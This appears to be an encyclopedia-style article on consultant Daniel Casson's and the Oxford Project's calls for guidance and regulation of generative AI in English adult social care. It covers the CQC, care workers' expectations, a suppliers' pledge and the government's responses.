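# Daniel Casson's calls for guidance and regulation of generative AI in adult social care

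## Daniel Casson and the rules on care in England

Daniel Casson is an English consultant on digital change in adult social care, the practical and personal support that adults with a disability, illness or other need receive at home, in care homes or in the community. Between 2021 and 2026 he publicly argued that the government, the care regulator and the sector's own bodies must say clearly how care staff may use new technology. His argument came to focus mainly on generative AI such as ChatGPT, which produces new text, images or sound on request. He made much of this argument jointly with Caroline Green of Oxford University and Katie Thorn of the Digital Care Hub, which helps care providers with technology.

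Casson called for both guidance and regulation. Guidance is an authority's explanation of how existing law applies to a new tool, and it creates no new duties. Regulation means binding rules that somebody can enforce. English care providers already worked under many such rules before chatbots arrived, and much of the difficulty was working out how those rules applied to a chatbot.

### Casson's career and clients

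Casson came to care from international development. He told the care home manager Liam Palmer, in an interview in *Digital Care Technology* (Palmer, 2021), that he had a degree in Arabic, had spent four years in Egypt in the mid-1990s and had worked in Bosnia and Kosovo. He then spent 12 years at Jewish Care, which at the time ran 13 care homes and five home care services. He joined as business development manager and was there when the organisation first brought in digital care records, which convinced him that technology would transform the work.

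Casson set up Casson Consulting in April 2019, according to his profile on the Global Observatory of Long-Term Care website. He is also an adviser to Care England, which represents care providers, and part of the Digital Care Hub. He founded the Oxford Project with Green and Thorn. The project, a collaboration on the responsible use of generative AI in care, began in February 2024.

Casson's clients include technology companies. In the profile he says "I work with tech companies", and he also lists councils, care providers and people who receive care. *What does Digital Social Care Mean*, an earlier article he wrote for Care England, describes a month in which he advised a council that was planning two new care homes, sat on an advisory group of NHSX (then the health service's technology unit), hosted a meeting of care software suppliers, and prepared a talk for Irish companies that wanted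 to enter the British care market. In May 2026 he wrote *From Promise to Practice* (Casson, 2026) for the website of The Access Group, a care software supplier with which he also runs a series of roundtables. In it he drew on his consultancy's work with the company and called the company's direction of travel "responsible, guided and focused on individuals".

Casson works with firms that gain when care providers buy technology, which affects how much weight his word alone should carry. Clear official advice would remove one reason for providers to hold back from buying. Binding rules could make sales harder, since suppliers might have more to prove first. People without products to sell were also concerned about the lack of advice. The Care Workers' Charity and ADASS, the association of council directors of adult social services, both endorsed the February 2024 statement from which the Oxford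 Project grew.

### Who can tell a care provider what to do

Care providers are organisations that deliver care, such as care homes and home care agencies, and in England nearly all of them are private. *Productivity and Responsible AI in Adult Social Care* (Hoskins and van Ark, 2025) reports that 97% of local care units were private in 2024. A care home manager therefore answers first to an owner or a board, and no public body runs the whole system the way a hospital trust runs its wards. The sector employed about 1.7 million people in 2023.

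The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) makes national policy and can set goals and standards. The government wants every provider to be "fully digitised" by the end of the current Parliament. *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* defines this as using an approved digital care record system and reaching a set level on the official data security toolkit. The government has also committed to new national standards for care technology. In *Clear the fog*, a blog post for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, Lobont (2026) contrasted the NHS, which has a ten-year plan that relies heavily on AI, with adult social care, which has no overarching vision of its own.

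Councils commission care by deciding what to buy for the people whose care they fund and contracting with providers to deliver it. They spent more than £27 billion on adult social care in 2023/24. Councils use a means test to decide who gets that help. Anyone with assets above £23,250 pays the full cost, and people with assets between £14,250 and £23,250 contribute on a sliding scale. The value of a person's home counts only if they move into a care home. A single care home may therefore have both council-funded residents and residents who pay for themselves. A council can write conditions about AI into its contract for the residents it funds, but that contract gives it much less control over the care of those who pay for themselves.

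Hoskins and van Ark describe councils under financial strain buying hours of care one placement at a time, which leaves little room for long partnerships in which councils and providers might try out new technology together. The Care Provider Alliance, which speaks for the sector's representative bodies, told the regulator that ratings should take account of the limits commissioners place on providers.

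That regulator is the Care Quality Commission (CQC), an independent body that registers, inspects and rates health and care services in England. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own regulators. As the CQC explains in its guide for users of digital technology, anyone who provides a regulated activity must register, and must show at registration and afterwards that the service meets the regulations. Inspectors use data and visits to judge whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well-led, and the CQC publishes the result.

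Hoskins and van Ark describe the CQC's powers as weaker. Drawing on earlier work, they write that it can intervene only in organisations already identified as being at risk. That is hard to reconcile with the legal duty to register and the continuing duty to comply, which apply to every provider of a regulated activity. Their point that the regulator lacks information is more persuasive. Nobody has an accurate record of how many people in England receive private care, and a regulator without enough data will struggle to notice a poor use of AI before it harms someone.

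Data protection law applies to all of these parties and to the companies that build the software. The Information Commissioner, who oversees that law, has published advice on AI for organisations in general.

### What care staff use generative AI for

The fullest account of actual use is *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, a 2025 white paper from the Institute for Ethics in AI that Casson wrote with Green, Thorn and two others. The collaboration interviewed care workers and listened to providers, family carers and people who receive care. Some staff were using ChatGPT or specialised products to draft activity plans, meeting notes and care plans (written records of what support a person needs and wants, and how staff will give it). This was especially common among care workers whose first language is not English, who used the tools to help them write in it. Others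 used AI to draft emails and letters, look up a person's symptoms to see what might be wrong, or talk to a chatbot about their own mental health.

The interviews show what people do with these tools but include no counts of how many do it. Many care workers said they had not started using them, mainly because they were unsure about policies and had other systems to help them.

Generative AI is attractive in care work because the job involves a lot of paperwork. The risks come partly from the technology itself. A model can produce false statements that sound as confident as true ones. The white paper gives the example of a care worker who asks how to help someone up after a fall. The answer may sound sensible but not be the safest method, or it may reflect practice that the sector has since dropped. Models can also reproduce prejudice from their training data, and staff who share that prejudice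 are unlikely to notice it.

Other risks come from how people use the tools. In a February 2024 statement, the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) and its partners listed entering personal data, failing to get informed consent from the people concerned, and failing to check the output. A care plan raises all of these risks. It holds details of a person's health, habits and family, and once a worker pastes them into a public chatbot, the care provider may be unable to find out where they are stored or who can see them. Even without a name, other details can be enough to identify someone.

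Even the Department of Health and Social Care, in *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), accepts that there is only limited evidence that generative AI can produce truly personalised care plans. A fluent plan that would suit almost any resident with the same diagnosis might contain no false sentence, and a hurried reviewer could pass it. The usual remedy for such problems is for staff to check every draft, but checking takes up some of the time that the tool was supposed to save. In *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*, Lepone (2026) reported for the news site LocalGov that care leaders in a 2026 survey named this checking as a new administrative burden.

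### How general duties apply to a chatbot

The CQC enforces regulations made in 2014 that set out deliberately general duties to the person receiving care. Its May 2026 statement, *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, picks out five that are relevant to AI. The right-hand column below applies each to an invented but ordinary case, in which a care worker pastes notes about a resident into a chatbot and asks for a draft care plan.

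| Regulation | General duty | What the manager has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 9: Person-centred care | Give people the right information to make choices | Whether to tell the resident that software drafted the plan |
| 10: Dignity and respect | Protect privacy and treat everyone fairly | Whether pasting in the notes breaches the resident's privacy |
| 11: Consent | Make sure that staff who ask for consent understand the care in question | Whether consent to care covers the use of AI in planning it |
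| 12: Safe care and treatment | Make sure that equipment is safe | Whether a chatbot counts as equipment, and what would show that it is safe |
| 17: Good governance | Manage risks and monitor outputs | How much checking is enough |

A manager can read all five duties and still not know whether the worker did something wrong. The CQC does not assess or approve particular technologies, so there is no approved list to consult. According to its guide for users of digital technology, inspectors might want to see that a tool is used safely and effectively, that staff are trained to use it, and that there is a way to report incidents. A data protection impact assessment, a written review of the risks to people's privacy, may help to show that the provider considered those risks beforehand. This guidance helps a manager introduce a tool she has already decided is acceptable, but leaves that decision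 to her.

There is a reasonable case for writing duties in general terms. A rule about specific software would soon be out of date, whereas a duty to provide safe care covers a hoist, a paper chart and a chatbot alike, and keeps responsibility with the organisation that delivers the care. Hoskins and van Ark also favour flexible regulation and warn against adding bureaucracy, but they want "clear, actionable guardrails" for managers. Under a general duty, a manager has to predict how an inspector will apply it. She may get a lower rating if she permits a chatbot and the inspector disagrees. If she bans it, staff lose its help or keep using it on their own phones without telling her.

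Large providers can pay for legal advice on such questions, but smaller ones mostly rely on a registered manager, the person in day-to-day charge of a service. There are too few registered managers. Hoskins and van Ark cite a 12% vacancy rate for the post, from figures published in 2020.

Care leaders in the 2026 survey saw unclear governance requirements as the greatest obstacle to using AI. However, only 26 people took part, and the organisations behind the research included Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, the Digital Care Hub and Care England, which had been calling for clarity for some time. Most of the 26 were already using AI every day, and many had written their own policies. Uncertainty about the rules had not stopped these respondents from using AI, but it had left each organisation to set its own limits.

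### Official advice before February 2024

When the Oxford group first met, buyers of digital technology already had some official help. There was the DTAC, an NHSX checklist of questions that buyers should ask suppliers, and a list of approved suppliers of digital care records. Both help managers choose a product, but they are not much help with a free chatbot that a care worker opens on her phone, because nobody buys it.

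The main source of advice on AI was the AI and Digital Regulations Service, a website that four public bodies launched in June 2023 with money from the NHS AI Lab. Its *Using this service* sets out each body's role. The CQC regulates care services, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The Health Research Authority protects patients and the public in research, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidance on how to improve health and social care. The four had been working together since 2021. In *Reflections on building the AI and Digital Regulations Service*, Flockenhaus (2024), a CQC policy manager, describes an early exercise to map where the bodies' remits met.

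The website brought these rules together for the developers who make a technology and the "adopters" who buy or use it. It covered social care from the start, but it originated in the health service. The launch announcement, the Health Research Authority's *One-stop-shop for artificial intelligence and digital regulations for health and social care* (2023), credits developers and NHS adopters with helping to build it. It quotes two users, a consultant radiologist and a hospital physicist, but no care home manager or home care worker. At the launch, the four bodies also promised access to specialist support and replies to individual enquiries. The site now states that it gives no direct advice, and it refers users elsewhere for support.

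A care provider could learn from it which body regulates which kind of product. That is valuable for products such as diagnostic software, where the MHRA may have a say before anyone uses it on a patient. Care England's *Wrap-Up of the Ethics in AI Summit at Oxford University* records that many AI systems in social care fall outside the rules on medical devices and so receive less scrutiny. For those systems, such as a general-purpose chatbot that tidies up care notes, the manager still had to rely on the CQC's general duties and data protection law.

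Scottish Care's *Statement on the responsible use of generative AI in social care published*, which announced the result of the Oxford meeting in February 2024, said there were "no guidelines" for providers, families or technology companies on what responsible use involved. Some existing rules did apply, but there was almost no guidance specific to generative AI in social care, and this remained the case for some time. In April 2025 Casson and his co-authors wrote that the CQC, a founder of the Regulations Service, had still published no clear guidance on bringing AI into care. They also wrote that nobody had yet settled what AI meant for the Care Act 2014 or for the law on people who lack mental capacity.

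## What Casson has said in articles, talks and the press

In 2021 Casson thought most talk of AI in care was premature. In *Intelligent automation in social care*, an article that followed a technology conference he had organised early that year, he wrote that such talk "is often not realistic for those of us working in care". He recommended starting with ordinary automation. His example was a care company that had set up Microsoft software to read the Covid test results its staff emailed in. The software followed fixed instructions and did not learn or generate text. It picked out names and dates, alerted a manager to any positive result, and helped identify staff who had not reported two tests in the past week.

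In the interview published in October 2021, Casson told Palmer that a year and a half earlier there had been no standards for digital tools in care, so buyers simply had to "trust the supplier". Some software companies had tried to set standards through their own association, but Casson gave more credit to NHSX and the Professional Record Standards Body, whose work meant that buyers were starting to get "an independent view of technology suppliers". This was an early form of his later case, since he wanted someone other than the seller to say what a good product was. But the standards he praised were meant to help buyers, and he did not ask for laws.

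### The talk to the CQC board

Casson also spoke about AI to the board of the CQC, probably around September 2021. His account of the talk, written for Care England, is undated, but he checked the links in its footnotes on 25 September that year. He had consulted care providers, technology suppliers and "some futurologists" beforehand. Peter Wyman, who chaired the CQC, asked about AI taking over the direct delivery of care. Casson had no definitive answer, but he thought it was a long way off, "if ever".

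Casson described suppliers adding AI to digital care records and to systems that monitor people remotely or by sound. The software looked for patterns in the data, and staff decided what to do about them. He was most optimistic about natural language processing, which lets computers work with ordinary speech and writing. He thought it could help professionals understand people with learning disabilities who have trouble expressing themselves. He also mentioned a company that was using it on complaint letters to the NHS to find out why people complain, and suggested that social care could do the same.

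Casson told the board that the sector hoped the CQC would use some of these AI techniques "to help refine its inspection processes". His account of the talk includes no other request to the regulator. He also mentioned the four public bodies that later launched the AI and Digital Regulations Service. He understood that they might interview care providers about what information on AI they needed, and said that Care England hoped to work with them.

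### The driverless-car comparison

Casson told the board that there was very little work in care on "neural net" approaches, by which he meant tools that would deliver care unsupervised. The label is misleading, because a neural network is a way of building a model, whether or not people supervise its use, and ChatGPT runs on one. He argued that a harmful decision by an unsupervised system would raise issues "too difficult to legislate for". He compared this with driverless cars, which he said had proved more reliable than people in some ways but were still uncommon, mainly because the law and insurers could not deal with what happens when something goes wrong.

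As the comparison shows, a good safety record does not settle who is responsible for the accidents that still happen. Suppose a machine fails to turn a resident in bed and she develops a pressure sore. Even if the machine is more reliable than the average night shift, her family will want to know whether to blame the manufacturer, the care home that installed it or the manager who relied on it.

Parliament could legislate for such cases by making the care provider liable whatever the cause and leaving the provider to recover the money from the supplier. Providers might think that unfair and refuse to buy the machine, but the law would be clear. There may also have been little work on unsupervised care tools in 2021 simply because the technology was not yet good enough. Casson called liability only one of the main reasons for this, and he said that cars had proved themselves in some respects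 but made no such claim for machines in care.

Harm is harder to trace to software in care than in driving. A crash happens at a particular time and place, but a bad care plan may do harm slowly, through too few drinks or too little walking, to someone whose health was already declining. Even with a clear law on who should pay, it could be very difficult to prove that the software was to blame.

The comparison also does not fit how care staff came to use generative AI. A care worker who asks a chatbot for a draft and then corrects it is more like a driver using a satnav, because she is still in control. She and her manager need to know what information she may enter and how carefully she must check the result. An authority can answer those questions by explaining existing law, but the unsupervised machine Casson described in 2021 might well require new law.

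### The ChatGPT article

Casson wrote about generative AI in *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social care in the UK*, an article for Care England. It is undated, but the file name of his photograph contains a timestamp for 7 March 2023, so he probably published it around then, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

He had asked ChatGPT to write a 500-word blog post on how care providers could use it, and admitted he was tempted to publish the result "lock, stock and barrel". He wrote his own article instead and quoted one paragraph from ChatGPT's, which suggested using AI to find people at risk of falls. The week before, he had led a seminar on AI with technology suppliers, and he was amazed at how closely the chatbot's text matched what they had said. One possible reason is that both promoted the technology. Casson concluded that ChatGPT was biased in favour of AI, though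 he thought this might be his fault for not asking for an unbiased critique.

In the article, Casson wrote that no one had "addressed the issue" of how a tool like ChatGPT could be used in everyday care. He suggested that it could write care plans "given the right information to input". He did not warn readers about privacy or the chatbot's tendency to make things up. He encouraged them to try it and see how they could use it "responsibly and with integrity", but did not explain what that meant.

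Casson wanted to put together "a compendium of how care providers are using AI", and asked readers to send in their experiences. He did not ask the government or the CQC for anything. Managers could get ideas from such a collection and might learn which uses had gone badly elsewhere, but they could not learn from it whether an inspector would object.

### Green's pilot study and the national press

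A year later Caroline Green raised risks that Casson's article had left out. In a pilot study she found that some care providers were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to create care plans, according to Reuben College's *AI in Social Care event at Reuben opens up discussion*, which gives no figure for how many. She warned that staff could compromise confidentiality by entering personal data, and that carers could cause harm by following faulty advice.

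*The Guardian* reported the findings on 10 March 2024. The law firm Akin Gump added the warning to its tracker of AI law under the same date, in *Oxford Study Warns of AI use in Creating Social Care Plans* (2024). According to its summary, a research fellow on the study also saw benefits, as chatbots could help with "administrative heavy work" and allow people "to revisit care plans more often". Quicker revision could improve care even if a chatbot's first drafts are mediocre, because people's needs change and a plan that takes hours to rewrite will often be out of date.

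Green and her institute carried out the study and issued the warning. By then Casson had helped organise the February 2024 meeting in Oxford, but neither the college nor the law firm mentions him.

### Conferences and the trade press, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 Casson often appeared alongside Green or Thorn, which makes it harder to tell his own views from the group's. On 16 September 2024 he was due to speak at the session "Creating Sector Guidance", where The Care Workers' Charity (2024) was launching a statement of care workers' expectations about AI. The other speakers included Green, Thorn, a care worker and a marketing director from The Access Group. The charity's announcement includes none of Casson's remarks.

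At the Oxford summit in March 2025, Casson and Thorn ran an interactive session. According to Care England, it dealt with rewarding the people who create AI tools, making the tools more accessible, and using the experience of people who receive care to build trust. Concerns about inequality and about cost-cutting in the name of efficiency also came up. Green made the point about the lack of official guidance in a separate talk. The group's Call to Action, launched that day, had a heading on regulation, but Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI* quotes Thorn, Green and the care minister, not Casson.

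That November, Casson hosted a London roundtable for about 30 care providers and specialists, convened by the Access Group's health and care business. The trade publication Social Care Today quoted him in *What we can all learn from care sector roundtable on AI* (2025) as saying that AI "isn't a future consideration – it's here now" and adding, "The challenge isn't whether to engage with AI but how to do so". Four years earlier, he had been telling care providers that AI was mostly unrealistic for them.

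The participants discussed what to do about care workers who use ChatGPT for care planning without proper safeguards. Much of the advice was about what each provider could do for itself. Nye Brown, chief executive of Hallmark Luxury Care Homes, described the company's workplace AI policy, which was meant to keep staff within the English and Welsh regulators' rules. Thorn wanted "clear employer guidance" and training in how to question what AI produces. She also asked providers to share their failures, which would be a more critical version of the compendium Casson proposed in 2023.

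Casson has also written about dementia. His GOLTC profile lists an article, "The human-AI partnership in dementia care: navigating ethical frontiers", for the November 2025 issue of the *Journal of Dementia Care*. In *Dementia care across borders*, apparently from early 2026, he compared England with Abu Dhabi and Egypt. He argued that tools such as smart homes and AI companions "should not be luxuries" and wanted more people to have access to them, but did not discuss regulating them.

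The strongest wording comes from Digital Care Hub slides for the 2026 ITEC conference on technology in care, where he and Thorn presented the project together. The slides describe the project as "set up to fill the void of good practice understanding and regulation". They also list driving "policy and regulatory change" among the aims of the alliance that was to succeed it. "Void" exaggerates the lack of regulation, because care providers already had general duties to meet. The project could write good practice for the sector, but it had no power to make binding rules.

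By contrast, in a May 2026 article for The Access Group, Casson listed "rising regulatory pressure" among the sector's long-standing problems. He warned that technology used mainly to prove compliance can make staff defensive. He called for governance, transparency and continuing evaluation, and suggested that software platforms could build in "ethical guardrails". Casson was unlikely to call for tougher rules for suppliers on a supplier's website, so the article is weak evidence about whether he would support them.

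### The argument for guidance, step by step

Taken together, the statements by Casson and his colleagues make an argument in four steps. Only some of it is in his own words.

1. *Care staff already use generative AI.* Casson said in November 2025 that AI is "here now". The more specific evidence about chatbots and care plans comes from Green's pilot study and the group's interviews.
2. *The rules do not say how to use it.* Casson wrote in 2023 that no one had addressed everyday use, though he was not writing about rules in particular. The "void" in regulation comes from the joint slides.
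3. *Uncertainty makes some people careless and others too cautious.* This comes mainly from the group. The white paper that Casson wrote with Green and Thorn reports that many care workers held back because they were unsure about policies, and the roundtable he hosted discussed use without safeguards.
4. *Those with authority must therefore state a position.* This, too, is a joint demand. Green put it in her own words in the University of Oxford's *Experts call for responsible use of generative AI in adult social care*, where she said it was necessary to address "the gap of knowledge and guidance" quickly.

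The third step is the weakest. Official guidance should help a cautious manager who will read whatever the CQC publishes. It is less clear that guidance would reach a tired care worker who pastes a resident's notes into a chatbot on her own phone. She may not realise there is a risk, or may know the risk and want the help anyway. The guidance would work for her only if her employer trained staff to follow it and checked what they were doing.

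Casson, speaking for himself, does not call for binding rules in any of the statements quoted here. He came closest in 2021, when he told the CQC board that unsupervised AI raised problems the law could not yet handle. But he gave this as one reason why there was so little work on such tools, and did not ask Parliament to act. To argue for binding rules rather than guidance alone, he would have to show that some care providers or suppliers would still behave badly once they knew what was expected of them.

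## What the Oxford Project asked of government and the regulator

On 1 February 2024, representatives of thirty organisations and individuals from adult social care met at Reuben College, Oxford, to discuss generative AI. Green, Thorn and Casson led the meeting. In Charity Digital's *Building a framework for the ethical use of AI*, they explain that new technology had often come into care before everyone it affected had a say, and that they did not want this to happen again. The meeting led to a short statement that went beyond a general complaint about missing guidance and listed what should be produced.

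### The February 2024 statement

The statement, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI (2024), called for a shared framework for the responsible use of generative AI within six months. The framework was to come from co-production, which means writing policy or guidance jointly with the people it affects. The group also wanted:

- practical guidelines on when and how to use the technology
- a plan to train the whole sector
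- a record of how people in care were already using it
- a collection of lessons from around the world
- clarity about the position of government and the regulator

The group set itself most of these tasks. Only the last depended on the authorities, whom the group asked to state a position rather than make a law. The CQC could have largely met that request by publishing a page on what inspectors would expect of a care plan drafted by a chatbot.

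The statement also said that the main purpose of AI in care should be to make care better, help people live more independently and support those who provide care. A care home that used a chatbot only to cut staff hours would not serve that purpose, even if every document the chatbot produced was accurate.

Twenty-six organisations are listed as endorsing the statement. They include care provider associations such as Care England and the Homecare Association, charities, the councils' social care directors, and software suppliers such as The Access Group and System C. Casson Consulting and the Digital Care Hub, which had helped organise the meeting, also signed. Neither DHSC nor the CQC is on the list, but this does not show that they disagreed, since a regulator would rarely sign a public request to itself. The group had broad support from the sector but no commitment from either body whose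 position it wanted to know.

The group had set itself a deadline of autumn 2024 for the framework, but the main guidance did not come out until March 2025. By then the collaboration had grown to more than 70 individuals and organisations, with a steering committee and separate working groups for care workers, care providers, technology suppliers and people who receive care.

### What care workers expected

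The care workers' group was the first to publish. Frontline staff from England, Wales and Scotland met at Reuben College in May 2024, and the Care Workers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* came out that September. It begins with the workers' descriptions of whole days without a break, unpaid training and professional opinions that often go unheard. They thought AI could help with some of this, but did not want responsibility for it to fall "on our shoulders alone".

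The Oxford Project expected the CQC and its counterparts in the other nations to train their own staff in AI and to have policies on it. It also said that regulators should explain good practice under each nation's regulations, and that inspectors should support care workers who were starting to use AI. "Now more than ever do we need supportive regulators," it wrote. None of these requests needs a new law.

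They mainly asked policymakers for more money for training and pay, to balance what was being invested in AI products. They also warned councils against treating AI as the answer to all the sector's problems.

The care workers made most of their requests to their employers. They wanted written policies on whether, when and how staff could use AI, and work devices so that they did not have to use their own phones. They also wanted employers to take full responsibility for any harm if staff had followed the procedures correctly. English law already makes employers liable for many of the mistakes their staff make at work, but this mainly helps the injured person claim compensation and does not stop an employer from disciplining the worker. A care provider could promise in its own policy not to do this, but only a binding rule could make every provider promise it.

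The statement also advises other care workers to get their employer's written permission before using generative AI, and to keep personal data out of tools like ChatGPT. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the manager, who may not know what the CQC will accept.

Unpaid carers and people who receive care worked on a separate report, published in February 2025. Think Local Act Personal's *Principles and priorities for the responsible use of Generative AI* (2025) describes the report as setting out principles for policy and practice, and areas where the government and regulators needed to act urgently.

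### The "I" and "we" statements

The group launched its main guidance at a summit of more than 150 people in Oxford on 27 March 2025. Under the guidance's central definition, AI use is responsible if it supports the fundamental values of care and does not "undermine, harm or unfairly breach" them. These values include human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing.

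The guidance turns these values into "I" and "we" statements. Scottish Care's chief executive, Donald Macaskill, worked on the project and writes in the organisation's *Can Ai enhance the humanness of care?* that the statements cover twelve areas, including accessibility, data privacy and accountability. People who receive care or work in it can use the "I" statements to check whether technology is being used responsibly. Care providers, councils and suppliers are meant to ask whether the "we" statements describe how they work. Care Talk notes that the statements describe what good use would look like and may not match people's current experience.

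Suppose a home care agency has begun to draft care plans with a chatbot, and its manager wants to check this against the area of choice and control. She could start from a client's point of view and ask him whether he knew about the chatbot and had a real chance to say no. Then she could ask whether the agency offers every client that choice. If the client didn't know about the chatbot, she can correct this by having staff raise the subject when they first assess someone's needs.

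The manager gets a better idea of what to ask from an exercise like this than from the CQC's general duties. But she cannot learn from it whether an inspector would treat the fault as a breach of the regulations on consent, because the group has no authority to interpret those regulations.

Managers may also find the project's supporting material inconsistent. Scottish Care's *AI and human rights* lists seven ethical principles from the Oxford institute: truth, transparency, equity, trust, accessibility, responsiveness and humanity. Thorn, in *How must artificial intelligence (AI) be used to help, not hinder*, describes a framework of six: fairness, transparency, accountability, safety, empowerment and sustainability. The lists overlap in meaning, but transparency is the only word they share.

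In her article, Thorn is more cautious than Casson was in 2023, when he suggested that ChatGPT could write care plans if it had the right information. She sees potential in using generative AI to summarise documents and draft standard messages, but reports "serious concerns" about using it to develop care plans or decide what people need.

### The suppliers' pledge

The summit also launched a pledge for technology companies, written by the project's suppliers' group. The idea came from suppliers taking part. In a conversation published on archive.tw, Green recalls them saying they wanted "to show people that we are responsible" and needed to work out what the group's definition meant for them in practice.

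Thorn and Casson's 2026 conference slides list the pledge's seven headings, which cover ethical innovation, responsible product development, the use of data, the inclusion of different kinds of people, openness, accountability, and continuing to learn and work with others. The heading on data is the most detailed, with sub-headings on working with and educating users, transparency, training, and managing risks and incidents. Care Talk reported that several suppliers had signed by the launch. In a sales meeting, a care provider can ask a company that has pledged transparency where residents' data is stored, for instance, and write the answer into the contract. If the answer isn't in the contract, the provider may have no remedy should the company break its word.

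### The six calls to action

The summit also issued a six-part Call to Action. The April 2025 white paper, which Casson wrote with Green, Thorn, John Boyle and Kate Jopling, gives it in full. The paper says who should act on each call but seldom what that would require, so the right-hand column below is a judgement based on the wording.

| Call | Who must act | Advice, money or law? |
|---|---|---|
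| 1. Use the "I" and "we" statements | Everyone with a stake in generative AI in care | Advice, which the group had already written |
| 2. Keep working together, with people who receive care and care workers taking an active part | Everyone working on generative AI in care | Some money, to pay for people's time |
| 3. Develop regulatory and accountability structures | UK governments, with the regulators | Advice at first, and probably law for any new duties or powers |
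| 4. Build the infrastructure for innovation in care | UK governments, with councils and others | Mainly money |
| 5. Develop new business models for care technology | UK governments, with councils and others | Mainly money, and perhaps new rules on buying technology or sharing data |
| 6. Make the promised national technology standards ethical and consistent with existing law | DHSC | Advice, unless the standards become compulsory |

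Only the third call is explicitly for something enforceable. Its heading is vague, but the explanation under it refers to "the need for clear and enforceable guidelines". In the white paper, Casson and his four co-authors say governments should recognise the gaps in regulation and name a body responsible for filling them. They expect care regulators, professional bodies and councils, which have safeguarding duties, to play a part. This joint call is the nearest thing to a demand for binding rules that carries Casson's name.

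"Enforceable guidelines" could mean several things. Ministers could ask Parliament to approve new duties on AI. It would be quicker for the CQC to publish guidance and consider it when judging whether providers have met their existing duties. Councils could also put conditions in their contracts, though these would not fully protect residents who pay for their own care. Thorn writes in her article that regulation, procurement and commissioning must all help to build in safeguards, which suggests she wanted all of these routes. The white paper does not specify which route it means, so a minister could publish non-statutory guidance, which creates no legal duty of its own, and say the call had been at least partly met.

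The fourth and fifth calls concern who gains from the technology more than its safety. The white paper argues that power is unevenly divided among large technology companies, small care providers, care workers and people who receive care, and that people do not always share in the rewards from products built with their data. It calls on governments to support business models that would do more for local communities, but does not give a budget or describe a particular model.

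The sixth call is the narrowest and probably the easiest to meet. DHSC had already promised national standards for care technology in England, so the group asked only that these standards respect human rights and equality law, and the Care Act's principle of promoting wellbeing. It offered its own work as a starting point.

### Can suppliers help write the rules?

The guidance and the pledge are voluntary, which is the obvious objection to them. The pledge's headings do not identify anyone to check whether a company keeps its word, and Care Talk's account of the launch mentions no penalty for breaking it. Any company that signs can advertise that it has done so, even if it is careless about keeping the pledge.

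Suppliers also took part in the work. Casson, whose clients include technology companies, says in his GOLTC profile that he chairs the project's Technology Suppliers group. The programme in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI and Social Care Summit* also lists him as chair of the session on the pledge at the project's second summit. Someone in his position has a reason to prefer a pledge that suppliers will happily sign to one that would lose them sales. This does not show that he weakened the pledge, but a reader who knew only his role would be right to want an independent check.

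Rivers (2025) reports in *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025* that Boyle, a co-author of Casson's who runs a consultancy, told the summit that users should share their personal data because "the risks are worth it for the benefits". On the same panel, Kate Hamblin, who directs the Centre for Care, a research centre, argued that people cannot meaningfully consent when the use of their data is biased and opaque. The white paper is closer to Hamblin's view, since it warns that users may not be able to tell how AI systems collect, store or share their data.

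The group's answer is co-production. In the University of Oxford's *Dr Caroline Green is keeping social care human in the age of AI* (2025), Green argues that it "challenges existing power dynamics" and that nobody will know how to design the technology well unless suppliers take part. The white paper describes some protections: a separate co-production group examined every working group's output, and private technology companies could join the steering group only on special terms. The stated purpose of those terms was to prevent an unfair competitive advantage, so they protected competing companies more than people in care.

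There is some evidence that people other than suppliers shaped the results. The care workers told developers that they did not want a "sales pitch" and expected fair pay for helping to design products, demands that suppliers would be unlikely to write for themselves. At the summit, Peter Zein, who advises Kent's council from his own experience of care, raised a problem that software companies alone might well have missed. He said that AI is fine "if you can talk or use your fingers" and that manufacturers were forgetting people who cannot.

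Co-production is a good reason to think that the guidance addresses the right questions. It does much less to resolve the concern about enforcement, because a jointly written promise is as easy to break as any other. The group seems to have accepted this, since the white paper says that responsible use needs systems to hold people and organisations accountable and, in its third call, asks governments to provide them.

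Green (2026) has since gone further. In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, she calls for minimum standards and a stronger role for governments and regulators. She warns of "care-washing", in which companies talk about dignity and wellbeing while serving their own interests. Her examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, but the care software firms that signed the pledge could abuse it in the same way.

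### The AI Alliance in Care

At the March 2025 summit, the group had announced a successor that would deal with practical matters such as how to evaluate AI tools, govern their use and support staff. In December 2025 the Institute for Ethics in AI called care leaders back to Oxford to review the project's guidance and decide what to do next. The new body was presented at the second summit, in March 2026, and by July it had become the AI Alliance in Care, which the institute describes as a community of good practice. A few months later, DHSC's guidance drew on the project's work.

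Green's description from July is more modest than the aim of policy and regulatory change in Thorn and Casson's slides. She describes the alliance as producing governance recommendations for technology companies and care providers. It cannot enforce them. Under the plan announced in 2025, a supplier could join by signing the pledge, so some companies that receive the recommendations may also help write them.

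## How the regulator and the government responded

The government already had plans for care technology when the Oxford Project issued its guidance and calls in March 2025. It had promised national standards and "trusted guidance" that January, according to *Digital technologies*, a presentation by the DHSC official who leads this work (Wise, 2025). In July, the minister Kinnock (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Social Services*, that the department was developing both so that people could buy care technology with more confidence. These plans covered care technology in general, but over the next sixteen months public bodies published four texts specifically about AI.

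### The July 2025 guidance

Digitising Social Care, an NHS England programme that helped care providers adopt technology, published the first of these texts in July 2025. The Homecare Association's *New guidance on AI in care delivery* (2025) describes the text as the findings of three meetings of care providers on how best to use AI. The text covered sensors, chatbots, facial recognition and data analysis. The news site Digital Health (2025) reported that it also covered support services and administration.

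Guidance that came out of providers' own meetings resembled the collection of experiences Casson had proposed in 2023. But the programme had no power to inspect or penalise anyone, and it could not speak for the CQC.

### The CQC's statement of May 2026

The CQC set out its position on 21 May 2026, more than two years after the Oxford group asked for it. In *AI in Adult Social Care*, a briefing on the website of VODG, an association of voluntary organisations that support disabled people, the adviser Keara Bowgen-Nicholas calls this the regulator's first formal statement on AI.

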